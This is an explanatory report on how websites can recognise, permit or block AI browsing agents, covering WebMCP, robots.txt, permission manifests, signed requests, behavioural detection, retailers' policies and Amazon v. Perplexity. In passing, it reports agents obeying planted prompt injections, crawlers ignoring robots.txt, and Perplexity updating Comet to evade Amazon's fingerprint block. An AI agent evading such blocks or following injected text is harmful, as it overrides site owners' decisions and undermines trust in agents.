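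neilosman-com.pages.dev suggests keeping JavaScript tools but requiring each one to lead to a real control that people can use. `book_room` would then have to operate the hotel's own booking form instead of going straight to the server. Software could check that the form exists, though not that it is any good. The same article explains why the author doesn't want simply to oppose WebMCP. Léonie Watson, who chairs the W3C's board and uses a screen reader, has described an assistant that lets her search for clothes, ask about them and fill a basket by voice. For her, it comes close to being the only way to shop for clothes independently.

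### Who should make agents safe?

Farolino argues that most of the security concerns about WebMCP apply to agents in general. He told the W3C TAG that an agent can type a social security number into a pizza site's ordinary form, and that no browser interface can prevent this. Protection has to come from other parts of the system, such as the agent's software. The problem would remain even if the W3C dropped the WebMCP proposal because of it.

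His Google colleague Sarah Drasner thinks WebMCP should be compared with what agents already do, which is read pages and guess. She also made the clearest argument for the site owner's control, saying that users are better off when a site's developers have more say over what happens, because the developers can tell the agent which tools only read information.

Atkinson, a TAG member, objected that building WebMCP into browsers would itself bring agents into the web platform, and that doing so before the security problems were solved would make matters worse. Lola Odelola, another member, said that the W3C shouldn't standardise a practice just because it exists, and that a benefit to authors doesn't justify putting users at risk.

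Farolino is right that agents overshare and obey planted text even without WebMCP. But the extra inputs Huang describes are partly a new problem, because a site can use a tool to ask the agent for information without showing the request on the screen. The browser could address this, even before agents become reliable, by showing the user what an agent is about to send. Drasner's argument also assumes that the site is honest, since a false hint that a tool is read-only protects nobody.

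### Where Mozilla and the TAG stand

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has been more open to WebMCP than WebKit has. In June one of its reviewers proposed a neutral position, according to neilosman-com.pages.dev, and was willing to revisit it once there was evidence of how sites used the interface. By August, Google's Farolino said that Mozilla agreed on the apparent need for declared actions beyond HTML and specifically supported the JavaScript version, though it had opinions about the design. In October Google and Mozilla were still working on the changes needed to gain Mozilla's support, and Farolino expected Mozilla to issue an updated position.

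Members of the W3C TAG have disagreed about WebMCP since their review began in June. Cáceres, who also contributed to WebKit's position, opened the review before WebMCP's proposers were ready. He told the group that the proposal might affect the web's architecture more than anything he had seen, and "quite naively so". Christian Liebel, another reviewer, liked the proposal, and by September he was recommending that the group report no consensus. In October the members were still debating how to label their verdict. Some feared that readers would notice only the word "satisfied" in "satisfied with concerns".

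On 26 October Liebel posted an interim comment, which he said was not a resolution. The W3C TAG accepts that agents can be slow, error-prone and expensive, and that WebMCP addresses this. But it worries that tools create a description of the page that only agents can use, and that some sites might eventually stop working for people who use a mouse, a keyboard or a screen reader. Users also might not know which tools a page offers, although ChatGPT's list of site tools partly addresses this. Some members want the group to work out the form-based version fully before browsers release the JavaScript one. The TAG also suggests a new name, such as "Tools", because the proposal has so little to do with MCP.

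The W3C TAG says the group should address these concerns before WebMCP ships, but its reviews are advisory, and Chromium had already planned a general release. The TAG will give its final verdict after it has considered Mozilla's updated position and the discussions at the W3C's October meeting in Dublin. It also plans a separate document on the security and privacy of browsing agents and how they act under a user's identity. None of the changes it has requested so far would require an agent to call `book_room`, or to tell the guest about the 48-hour limit when it does.

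## How can a site recognise agents and tell them what is allowed?

A hotel that wants to decide which agents can use its site, and for what, has to state a rule, recognise the visitors it applies to, and enforce it against those who ignore it. WebMCP does none of this, because a page's tools are open to any agent connected to the browser.

Site owners can easily confuse these jobs, because different software does each one. When OpenAI's crawlers can't open an advertiser's pages, OpenAI tells the advertiser to check its robots.txt file and then, separately, any bot protection from a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai. The file may allow a crawler that the bot protection blocks. Lee's *Say it once*, a Cloudflare announcement, describes the opposite case, in which sites disallow a crawler in robots.txt but never block it. Some operators treat that mismatch as a reason to ignore the robots.txt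 rule.

### Asking in robots.txt

Site owners have been writing robots.txt files since 1994. A hotel that wanted to stay out of AI training and keep ChatGPT away from its booking pages could publish this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /booking/

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

The slash after GPTBot's name covers the whole site, so OpenAI's training crawler should stay away. Visits triggered by a user, which use the name ChatGPT-User, should avoid only the booking pages. The asterisk stands for all other bots. Whatever its legal force, the file is technically only a request, and a program that never reads it can open every page.

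Robots.txt works fairly well for crawlers, which can read the file before they start and mostly need to know which addresses to skip. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that the major search engines have consistently followed robots.txt. They think such files work when site owners and their visitors have compatible goals.

A user-directed agent does more than fetch addresses. The hotel might let an agent look up prices on the booking page as long as it asks the guest before pressing "Book", but robots.txt can't express that condition. Providers also disagree about whether the file should apply to these agents. A person who opens the hotel's page doesn't check robots.txt first, and some providers think an agent sent by that person doesn't need to either.

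The table gives the current policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for visits that a user triggers, and Perplexity's policy as Search Engine Journal reports it.

| Provider | Name on these visits | Does it follow robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply" |
| Google | Google-Agent | Generally not |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Yes |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally not |

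OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all give the same reason, that a person started the visit. Google says its common crawlers, by contrast, always respect the file when they crawl automatically.

These policies are fairly new. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, OpenAI removed its commitment to robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User in December 2025, and Anthropic published its own commitment in February 2026.

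Anthropic's promise about Claude-User also covers only pages fetched so that Claude can answer a question. When Claude carries out a task in a browser that Anthropic hosts, Anthropic uses a different name for the visit, Claude-Agent, which it documents separately. A hotel that disallows Claude-User can't assume that this also keeps out an agent trying to book a room.

### How often agents comply

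ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt, according to figures in Search Engine Journal. Bytespider and Youbot did the same on a similar share of the sites that had named them. ChatGPT-User's behaviour doesn't contradict OpenAI's current policy, but it was different in August 2025, when Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* reported that ChatGPT-User read the file and stopped when a site disallowed it. OpenAI's change of policy probably explains much of the difference, although Cloudflare's single test and a survey of live sites aren't directly comparable.

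The survey figure counts sites rather than visits, so a bot that obeyed the file 99 times and ignored it once would count the same as a bot that never read it. The figure also covers only which pages a bot opened. Researchers would find it harder to measure whether agents that fill in forms and make payments follow a site's rules, because many of those agents identify themselves as ordinary browsers.

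Most sites don't disallow these agents. Few European sites have made use of Anthropic's promise, as only 9% disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. For Perplexity-User, the figures are 13% in Europe and 26% in North America.

### Rules about clicks and bookings

Marro and colleagues propose a file called agent-permissions.json, which would tell agents what they can do on a page as well as which pages they can open. They call it a permission manifest. Apart from a short block of metadata, the hotel's manifest could look like this:

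```
{
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#room-search",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "rate_limit":
        { "max_requests": 20, "window_seconds": 3600 } } },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#book",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    { "directive": "MUST",
      "description": "Before booking, tell the user that free
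        cancellation ends 48 hours before arrival." },
    { "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Add insurance unless the user asks." }
  ]
}
```

The resource rules apply to particular parts of the page, which the hotel identifies with selectors, a notation web developers already use for styling. In this example, an agent can search for rooms up to 20 times an hour and can press "Book" only after a person has confirmed. The agent's software can check these rules before each click and block any click that would break them, even if the model no longer accounts for the rule. Marro and colleagues wrote a Python library that helps agent software do this.

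The action guidelines are less reliable because they go to the model as text, which it may misread or overlook. The hotel's most important rule is that the agent must tell the guest about the 48-hour limit. This rule can only be a guideline because no button on the page corresponds to it.

A manifest can also point agents to a better route, such as the hotel's MCP server. Site owners can write a manifest by hand or use Marro and colleagues' tool, which searches a site and turns plain instructions like "don't let agents register an account" into rules.

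Nothing forces an agent to read the manifest. Marro and colleagues chose to leave out enforcement because small sites couldn't afford to run it. They expect providers to comply because compliant agents would face fewer blocks, and they suspect that many agents would follow such rules if given the chance. Their only evidence is the example of search crawlers, not measurements. The hotel also couldn't check every rule itself, since it can count an agent's searches but can't see whether a person approved the booking.

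The guidelines, like VOIX's context element, could contain prompt injections, so Marro and colleagues recommend that agent software treat the manifest as untrusted and check it against the user's intent. This is sensible, but it leaves the agent provider to decide which of the hotel's guidelines the model follows.

### Preferences about content

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a simpler set of signals about how AI systems use content. *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) shows how a site could add the line `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` to robots.txt or send it with each page. With this line, the hotel would be asking AI companies not to train models on its text.

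*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines only two uses that a site can allow or refuse: training a model and search. Search means directing people to the original page, and doesn't include summarising it. Neither use covers an agent that reads a hotel's page to book a room.

Even this short list is unsettled. According to notes from the IETF working group, an earlier version failed to win consensus, and the chairs then cut back the contentious terms. Keller and Thomson say their August draft doesn't reflect consensus either. They also write that preferences "are not a security mechanism", and they let whoever receives a preference decide whether to follow it.

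On 30 October 2026, before the standard was final, Anthropic began to recognise a "no AI training" signal that follows a draft based on the group's work. A rule that names ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, takes priority over this signal.

Cloudflare is testing a signal that is more relevant to agents. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, describe a setting called `use=immediate`, which allows a visitor to interact with a page but asks it not to store or reuse anything. This might suit a hotel that welcomes bookings from agents but doesn't want other companies to store its room descriptions. The setting doesn't limit what an agent can book.

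### How a signed agent proves where it comes from

If a hotel's rules differ between agents, the hotel needs to know which agent is visiting its site. The easiest clue is the name that the visitor's software sends with each request, but Cloudflare warns that any program can send any name. The site can also check the visitor's IP address against the lists that some providers publish, as Google does for Google-Agent.

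Signatures are harder to fake. The provider creates a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that matches the public key. The developer Willison examined the signed requests that ChatGPT's remote agent sends. A visit by that agent to the hotel's site would go roughly as follows.

1. OpenAI has already published its public key at a fixed location on ChatGPT's own domain.
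2. The agent's software prepares a request for the hotel's page and signs parts of it with the private key. It includes a timestamp, a one-time value that helps sites to spot copied requests, and a label for Web Bot Auth, the emerging system for signing agents' requests.
3. The request reaches the hotel with the signature and a header that names ChatGPT's domain as the signer.
4. The hotel's server, or a company such as Cloudflare working on its behalf, gets the public key from that domain and checks the signature against the request.
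5. If they match, the hotel applies its rule for ChatGPT's agent. If they don't, someone may have altered the request or used ChatGPT's name without having the key.

A valid signature proves that the request came from someone with OpenAI's private key and that nobody has changed the signed parts. It doesn't prove that the guest agreed to the booking or has heard about the 48-hour limit, because the guest signs nothing. It also doesn't show that the agent will follow the hotel's rules.

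The signature may not identify the business that sent the agent. In 2025, Cloudflare's *The age of agents* listed four services as its first "signed agents", including Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which provide remote browsers to their customers. A signature from one of those services doesn't show whether the customer is a guest's travel assistant or a rival hotel collecting prices.

Lee and Becker point out that a site owner might trust Stripe, the payments company, without trusting everyone who has connected Stripe's tools to a personal project. They propose that services add a header naming the operator behind a request, such as `Forwarded: for="openai"`. The site owner would have to trust the service to fill in the header honestly.

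Signing is also voluntary. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern as agents that don't take part. Participating agents can choose which requests to sign. TollBit (2026), a company that helps publishers charge for AI traffic, reports that Google was experimenting with signatures for Google-Agent in April. The hotel can't treat an unsigned visitor as suspicious, because people don't sign their visits either.

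### An agent in the guest's own browser

If a guest asks a local agent to use her everyday Chrome browser to book a hotel room, the hotel receives a request from her home internet connection, under Chrome's ordinary name and with her login. A robots.txt rule for ChatGPT-User doesn't apply, because the request doesn't carry that name. The server addresses that agent providers publish don't help either, because the request comes from her own connection.

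The hotel could still look at how the visitor behaves. Wang and colleagues built a test website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum. They recorded 1,000 sessions for each of seven agents and 546 sessions by 56 students, then trained a program to tell the eight groups apart. The program used browser details, such as screen size, installed fonts and number of processor cores, as well as how each visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse.

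The table shows the program's F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when the program misses members of a group or puts the wrong sessions in it. For the new tasks, the researchers trained the program on two tasks and tested it on the third.

| Evidence | Same tasks as in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Browser details | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

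People moved the mouse along a continuous path, whereas all seven agents jumped straight to where they clicked. Some agents also pasted text into a field instead of typing it. ChatGPT's agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with Ctrl+V, which is not the Mac shortcut.

The scores for browser details and behaviour combined probably overstate how well the program would work for a real hotel. The researchers ran the local agents on a few of their own computers, while the students used theirs, so the browser details partly revealed whose computer it was. An agent in the guest's own browser would have much the same browser details as the guest. The program would then have to rely mainly on behaviour, which worked much less well on new tasks.

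Behaviour also takes time to observe. The program took about a minute to reach its best accuracy with both kinds of evidence, and about three minutes with behaviour alone. But in nekuda's test, agents with declared tools booked a haircut in 9 to 15 seconds. Agents' habits may change with any update, and Wang and colleagues expect detection to become an arms race as agents behave more like people.

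### Blocking and its mistakes

Many site owners leave enforcement to an infrastructure company. Lee and Becker say that more than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, so its default settings affect a large part of the web. Cloudflare lets all its customers set separate rules for three kinds of automated visitor: Search, Agent and Training. The Agent category includes ChatGPT-User and agents that operate a person's own Chrome browser.

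In July 2026 Lee and Becker announced that Cloudflare would block the Agent and Training categories by default on pages with ads, for new domains from 15 September. But on 21 August Lee announced milder defaults, under which a new site starts with no blocks on any of the three categories. If the owner says the site earns money from ads, Cloudflare sets Training to "Disallow". That setting adds a request to robots.txt and still blocks crawlers that combine search with training unless they meet Cloudflare's transparency rules. Neither default blocks agents, but an owner can block them on pages with ads or across the whole site.

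Cloudflare's other protections may still block agents. Lee and Becker wrote in July that Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default, and it isn't clear whether the August change affected that. The three categories are also too broad for some rules. Cloudflare tracks checkout actions in a separate category, Transact, but doesn't list it among the settings for all customers. A hotel on the free plan therefore couldn't use the basic settings to let agents search for rooms but not book them.

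Blocking works only if Cloudflare recognises the agent. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots and sent all seven agents to their test site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Meta's Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself, and the other six completed their tasks. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but the companies' agents in the local browser carried on. The researchers published these results in May, before Cloudflare introduced the Agent setting, which may do better.

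A stricter detector would catch more agents but could also block more people. Suppose the hotel's site gets 10,000 visits a month, 100 of them from agents. A detector that caught every agent but misjudged 1% of people would block 100 agents and 99 people. The program in *FP-Agent* made no mistakes when it had both kinds of evidence, but the researchers tested it on only about 109 human sessions. A detector that misjudged 1% of people would still make no mistakes on that many sessions about a third of the time.

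Some people are also more likely than others to look like agents. A guest who navigates by keyboard, or whose password manager fills in the form, may produce as little mouse movement as an agent. All the participants in *FP-Agent* were undergraduates, and the researchers accept that they don't reflect the full range of human behaviour.

Sites also turn away people whose agents are doing nothing wrong. Parvez (2026) reports in *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* that some sites mistake agents for scrapers, programs that copy content in bulk. Marro and colleagues warn that blanket blocks and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to tell people from programs, also shut out accessibility tools. If the hotel blocks agents, it also keeps out any blind guest who can't use its calendar without one.

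CAPTCHAs may most restrict the providers that follow the rules. Anthropic says its bots won't try to bypass CAPTCHAs on sites they crawl, while Wang and colleagues note that some agents can solve them. Anthropic also warns that blocking its bots by internet address may prevent them from reading robots.txt, where the site has stated its rules.

The hotel could instead admit only signed agents, but a guest who runs an open-source agent at home may have no company to sign for it. Lee and Becker acknowledge a similar problem with their own proposals, which may not work for people who can't safely be identified.

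For some purposes, the hotel doesn't need to know whether its visitor is an agent. It can limit the number of unpaid bookings per account. It can also email every guest the cancellation deadline straight after booking, while there is usually still time to cancel for free.

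## Which businesses admit agents, and on what terms?

In the autumn of 2026, many large businesses had to decide whether to let agents in. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September, and people were soon sending it and its rivals to shops, airlines and banks. According to The Verge's report of 17 October, quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), some businesses refused agents, Yelp admitted those that paid, and Shopify and Walmart opened their shops to agents.

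The table compares these policies. The last column is partly guesswork, since companies rarely announce such interests.

| Business | Policy | Reason given | Likely commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks Muse and other outside agents | Security, privacy and transparency | Advertising and add-on sales |
| JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab | Block agents from customers' accounts | Security | Avoiding fraud and keeping deposits |
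| Delta Air Lines | Stops agents from booking tickets | None quoted | Selling upgrades and extras directly |
| Yelp | Admits agents that pay for its data licence | None quoted | Licence fees |
| Shopify | Opens its network of shops to agents | None quoted | More sales for the shops that pay it |
| Walmart | Offers agents a separate route | Agents find its ordinary site slow and error-prone | Regular household orders |

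### Amazon's refusal

Amazon asked Meta to remove its shop from Muse and then blocked the agent, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon complained that Muse captured customers' login details and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or which company ran it. Meta says that the model never receives a password, because Muse keeps login details in secure storage on Meta's cloud. Both companies could be right, because customers could give Meta their Amazon login and Meta's system could enter it without passing the password to the model.

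Amazon also holds that an agent needs the shop's agreement. If disclosure had been its only concern, it could have asked Meta to label Muse's visits. In a statement about Perplexity's Comet browser, Amazon compared agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it said respect a business's decision about whether to take part. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a delivery app advertises restaurants to the public, while Muse shops for the person who sent it.

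Amazon's interest in showing people ads probably matters too. TechSpot, citing Forbes, reports that Amazon's advertising revenue was $68 billion last year, about 10% of its total revenue.

Amazon is also building competing products. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, and Buy for Me, an experimental agent that buys from other retailers inside Amazon's app. It adds that Amazon has signalled that it is open to working with outside agents in future, so the refusal may partly be a bargaining position. Blocking agents became more important to Amazon in August, when an appeals court lifted Amazon's injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, as Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) report.

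### Banks, an airline and Yelp

JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab have a stronger security argument for restricting agents than Amazon does. A shop can usually take back a mistaken purchase, but a bank may never recover money that an agent has sent to a thief. The banks could also lose money to agents that work as intended, because they profit when customers don't move their spare cash to wherever it earns the most interest, and a customer might tell an agent to do that.

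Delta's rule may have more to do with sales. Airlines earn money from upgrades, baggage and loyalty schemes, and Delta probably wants to offer these to passengers itself.

Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, told TechCrunch that it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. OpenAI had already licensed Yelp's content in July, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Licenses Content From Yelp, Looks To Be Building Ad Network* (2026). Neely (2026), a governance adviser who commented on The Verge's report, sees Yelp's policy as a way to charge for access rather than a matter of principle.

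An entry fee suits Yelp because an agent can get what it needs from the reviews and leave without buying anything. A fee would make little sense for the hotel, which earns its money when the guest books. Yelp's policy also affects the restaurants it lists, which have no say in it. If an agent's provider doesn't pay, the agent can't read reviews of them on Yelp.

Some sites block agents by accident. Muse ran into bot checks even at Walmart, one of Meta's partners, according to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting. Even with a business deal, an agent may be blocked unless the retailer changes its bot protection or gives agents another way in.

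### Buying detergent from Walmart through Muse

On 21 October, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced an Agent Gateway, which connects outside agents to its shop, along with Agent Profiles for customers and new terms for AI agents. Walmart thinks the Gateway will work better for agents than its customer-facing site, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). The Gateway started as a test version for companies and developers.

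Suppose a customer wants Muse to buy laundry detergent. According to AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) and other reports, the purchase would go roughly as follows.

1. The customer opens Muse and signs in to their Walmart account. In the Agent Profile, a part of the account set aside for agents, they can require approval for every purchase or let Muse spend up to a limit, such as $50.
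2. The customer asks for detergent, and Muse searches Walmart's shop through the Gateway.
3. Walmart sends back a list of products. Muse can choose only from that list.
4. Muse compares the products and recommends or selects one.
5. The customer approves the purchase if the profile requires it. Muse never sees the card number.
6. Walmart adds the order to a history of the agent's purchases, which it keeps separate from the customer's own orders.

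The table shows how this arrangement divides control between the two companies.

| | Walmart | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Runs the Gateway and sets terms for agents | Connects Muse to the Gateway |
| Ranking | Decides which products Muse receives | Supplies the agent that chooses among them |
| Checkout | Provides the spending limits and approval settings | Provides the app in which the customer shops |
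| Customer record | Keeps the orders and the customer's shopping history | Receives the customer's request but not their Walmart history |

Walmart has regained much of the control that site owners lose when an agent interprets their pages. An agent browsing the ordinary site can search again, change the filters or open the second page of results, but through the Gateway it depends on the list Walmart sends. Manic (2026) points out in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks that list. If Walmart put its most profitable detergent first, a customer might take it for Muse's independent choice. Sellers have gained no control, because they can't see why their product is missing.

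Meta decides where Muse looks. The Verge also names Gap, Sephora and Best Buy among Muse's retail partners, so Muse can choose between several shops for many purchases. Walmart's list matters only if Muse requests it. When a customer names Walmart, Muse no longer chooses the shop, so Walmart has a reason to want people to sign in and shop there routinely. Walmart tells investors in *Morgan Stanley TMT Conference 2026* (2026) that agents could automate weekly purchases such as laundry detergent. Once an order repeats automatically, the agent may have little need to compare prices elsewhere.

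Walmart's system also partly addresses Amazon's security complaint. Muse works in a separate profile, with a spending limit and no access to card numbers. A shop worried about agents misusing accounts can therefore restrict them instead of blocking them completely, at least if it is large enough to build such controls.

The spending limit doesn't settle who pays for a mistake, a question that Rijo (2026) raises in *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*. Muse could stay under $50 and still order a detergent that gives the customer a rash. Walmart compares the arrangement to adding an authorised user to a credit card, according to eNCA's *Walmart welcomes AI agents as Anthropic launches its own* (2026). Cardholders normally have to pay for what an authorised user buys, so the comparison suggests the customer would be responsible. The separate order history should at least make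 it easy to show that Muse placed the order.

Muse can also shop without a special connection to the retailer. It has its own browser and pays with a card generated for each purchase, PPC Land reports. US customers can connect Muse to Link, Stripe's payment service, and let it buy from businesses across the internet. A shop that Muse uses this way may not have agreed to any terms for agents.

### Who writes the shared rules?

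The Gateway connects agents to Walmart and its subsidiary Sam's Club. Several groups of companies have also proposed commerce protocols, which are shared formats for the messages that agents and businesses exchange. OpenAI and Stripe back the Agentic Commerce Protocol, while Google and Shopify back the Universal Commerce Protocol. In January, Walmart agreed to offer products through Google's Gemini in a partnership built on the Universal Commerce Protocol, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Teams With Google to Promote 'Agent-Led Commerce'*.

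In October, Meta, Walmart, Stripe and the start-up Sierra added a third proposal, the personal agent protocol. BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents* reports that the protocol should let businesses tell agents from people and see what agents do on their sites. Sierra's Bret Taylor, who also chairs OpenAI, leads the work, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had joined when the group announced the protocol.

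A protocol can set the format of a sale without settling who controls the rest. If the hotel adopted one, it would control the facts it sends but not what the guest sees, as with declared tools. The protocol's designers would decide whether the cancellation deadline had its own field or had to go in a general description, and the agent provider could still rank the hotel below its competitors.

Large retailers can negotiate for more than the standard format. In Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision*, Walmart describes placing a "Walmart-powered experience" inside ChatGPT and Gemini, where its own agent works with the provider's. Walmart says this keeps it from becoming invisible to the customer. The hotel would probably not be able to get OpenAI to include its booking assistant in the same way.

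Walmart works with Google, OpenAI and Meta. If one of them changed its terms, Walmart could direct customers to the other two. A family-run hotel would probably connect to whichever protocols its booking software supported, so the software supplier would make that choice for it.

### Merchants who had little say

Shopify makes some of these choices for the shops that use its software. Albu (2026) reports in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* that Shopify's agreement with Meta lets Muse, Meta's AI, buy from those shops through Shop Pay, Shopify's payment service. A small shop gets a checkout that agents can use without negotiating with Meta or writing code. But because Meta made the deal with Shopify, a shop that wants different terms has nobody at Meta to bargain with.

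Neely writes that Google automatically enrolled Shopify merchants in its agent checkout. He mentions this only in passing and doesn't say whether Google notified merchants or let them opt out, so it is weak evidence that anyone was forced to take part. Automatic enrolment would matter even if opting out were easy, because many small merchants never change default settings, and some might first learn of the scheme when a customer complained about an order.

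The evidence about Amazon's own agent is better. In January, Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026) described the experience of Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon. Around Christmas she received a flurry of orders from strange email addresses ending in "buyforme.amazon". Amazon had copied her product listings and was buying from her shop on behalf of its customers. She didn't mind at first, because the orders brought in business, but then people started to complain.

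Amazon's conduct here is hard to reconcile with its complaint about Muse. It wants outside agents to respect a shop's decision about whether to take part, but its own agent bought from a shop that had made no such decision. Amazon can block another company's agent from its site, but Burzio learned about Amazon's agent only from the orders.

### Who needs whom?

According to Neely, Meta responded to the blocks on Muse by arguing that a business that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer using it. Ginzburg (2026) similarly warns in *If you block an AI agent, you are teaching it to recommend someone else* that agents don't complain when a business refuses them, but stop sending it customers. Ginzburg runs an AI company, so he has an interest in persuading businesses to admit agents.

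The argument against blocking agents applies to some businesses much more than others. If JPMorgan blocks them, it may annoy its customers, but it won't lose the visit to a competitor, because nobody can check a JPMorgan balance at another bank. A hotel can lose the booking, since a guest who asks an agent for a refundable room under €150 may never have heard of that hotel. If the hotel blocks the agent, the agent will find another one. The guest won't know the first hotel was an option, and the hotel won't know it missed a possible booking.

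Whether a business admits agents also depends on its other income. Suppose 100 customers want to use an agent to place an order with a large online shop. If the shop admits the agent, it earns $5 on each order, or $500 in total. If it blocks the agent, some customers leave, but those who stay browse for themselves and see ads that earn the shop another $10 per customer. If half the customers left, the shop would still earn $750. Blocking would earn less than admitting the agent only if at least 67 of the 100 left. This invented example ignores customers who leave for good, but it shows why a shop with a large advertising business might accept losing many orders. The hotel sells no advertising and has few extras to offer, so it would lose money with almost every guest who left.

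The published figures don't show how many customers leave. AiSeek reports that people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by 21 October, but a download isn't a purchase. Stripe says Link has over 300 million users, but that figure counts everyone who pays with Link, not just those who let an agent use it. According to Adobe, Americans spent $11.8 billion online on Black Friday in 2025. If a tenth of Muse's downloads had each led to a $100 purchase on a day like that, the total would have been $100 million, less than 1% of the spending. With numbers like these, Amazon could wait without losing many sales.

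Agent providers may be in more of a hurry than retailers to agree on access. An agent that can't use Amazon, book a Delta flight or check a bank balance is much less useful, and people may give up on it before retailers notice any loss. In *Amazon's fight with Meta*, Bishop (2026) questions whether shoppers want agents at all.

By December, neither site owners nor agent providers had won. Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) reported on 10 November that Amazon was still blocking agents. Later that month, Walmart opened its Black Friday deals to Muse, and Meta launched the agent in Britain with eight retail partners, including ASOS, Marks and Spencer and Sainsbury's, as AiSeek's *Meta brings Muse to the UK* (2026) reports. Each retailer has more to lose by pulling out when its competitors take part, because Muse could send its customers to them. Fashion shops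 could bargain better with Meta together, but they are also competing for the orders that Muse brings.

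## Can a site owner use the law to keep an agent out?

Amazon can block an agent that it recognises, but an agent in a customer's own browser looks much like the customer. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI agent called the Assistant, under laws written to stop hackers. *Amazon v. Perplexity* led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on whether those laws cover such agents, and Amazon lost. The case continues, now with more emphasis on contract law.

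### How Comet shopped on Amazon

Comet runs on the user's computer and loads pages like any other browser. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, which the Assistant follows in the browser. Perplexity says Comet stores a user's Amazon login only on the user's device (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

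The dispute began in November 2024, when Amazon discovered that Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" feature was placing orders through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the shop until the two companies settled terms. Amazon says Perplexity broke this agreement through a later product, Comet.

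Amazon demanded that the Assistant identify itself in its user-agent string, the name that software sends with each request. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet was disguised as Google Chrome. Accurate identification would also have let Amazon block the Assistant, so Perplexity had a reason to refuse. Amazon then blocked Comet by its digital fingerprint, the technical details that distinguish one browser from another. Perplexity released an update that evaded the block, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*.

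Each company accused the other of hiding its motives. Amazon's complaint compared Perplexity to an intruder who uses "code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity replied that Amazon mainly feared losing the attention it sells to advertisers. FindLaw reports that Amazon disputed this and said the Assistant made shopping worse for its customers.

### The customer's permission and Amazon's authorisation

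Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 US federal law that makes it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation and lets victims sue. To win, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon made a similar claim under a Californian law.

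On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' accounts until the case ended. Courthouse News reports that she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered those accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, a customer can share a login with Perplexity but can't authorize it to enter Amazon's computers. She also thought the order would do Perplexity limited harm, since people could still use Comet on other sites.

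Courts had already distinguished permission from authorisation. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, Power Ventures let people view their accounts on several social networks in one place and, with their permission, used their Facebook accounts to send promotional messages. Facebook told the company to stop and blocked its internet address, but it continued from other addresses. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that Power Ventures had broken the CFAA by continuing after Facebook's warning. The court compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. Once the bank has thrown him out, the friend's permission doesn't entitle him to return.

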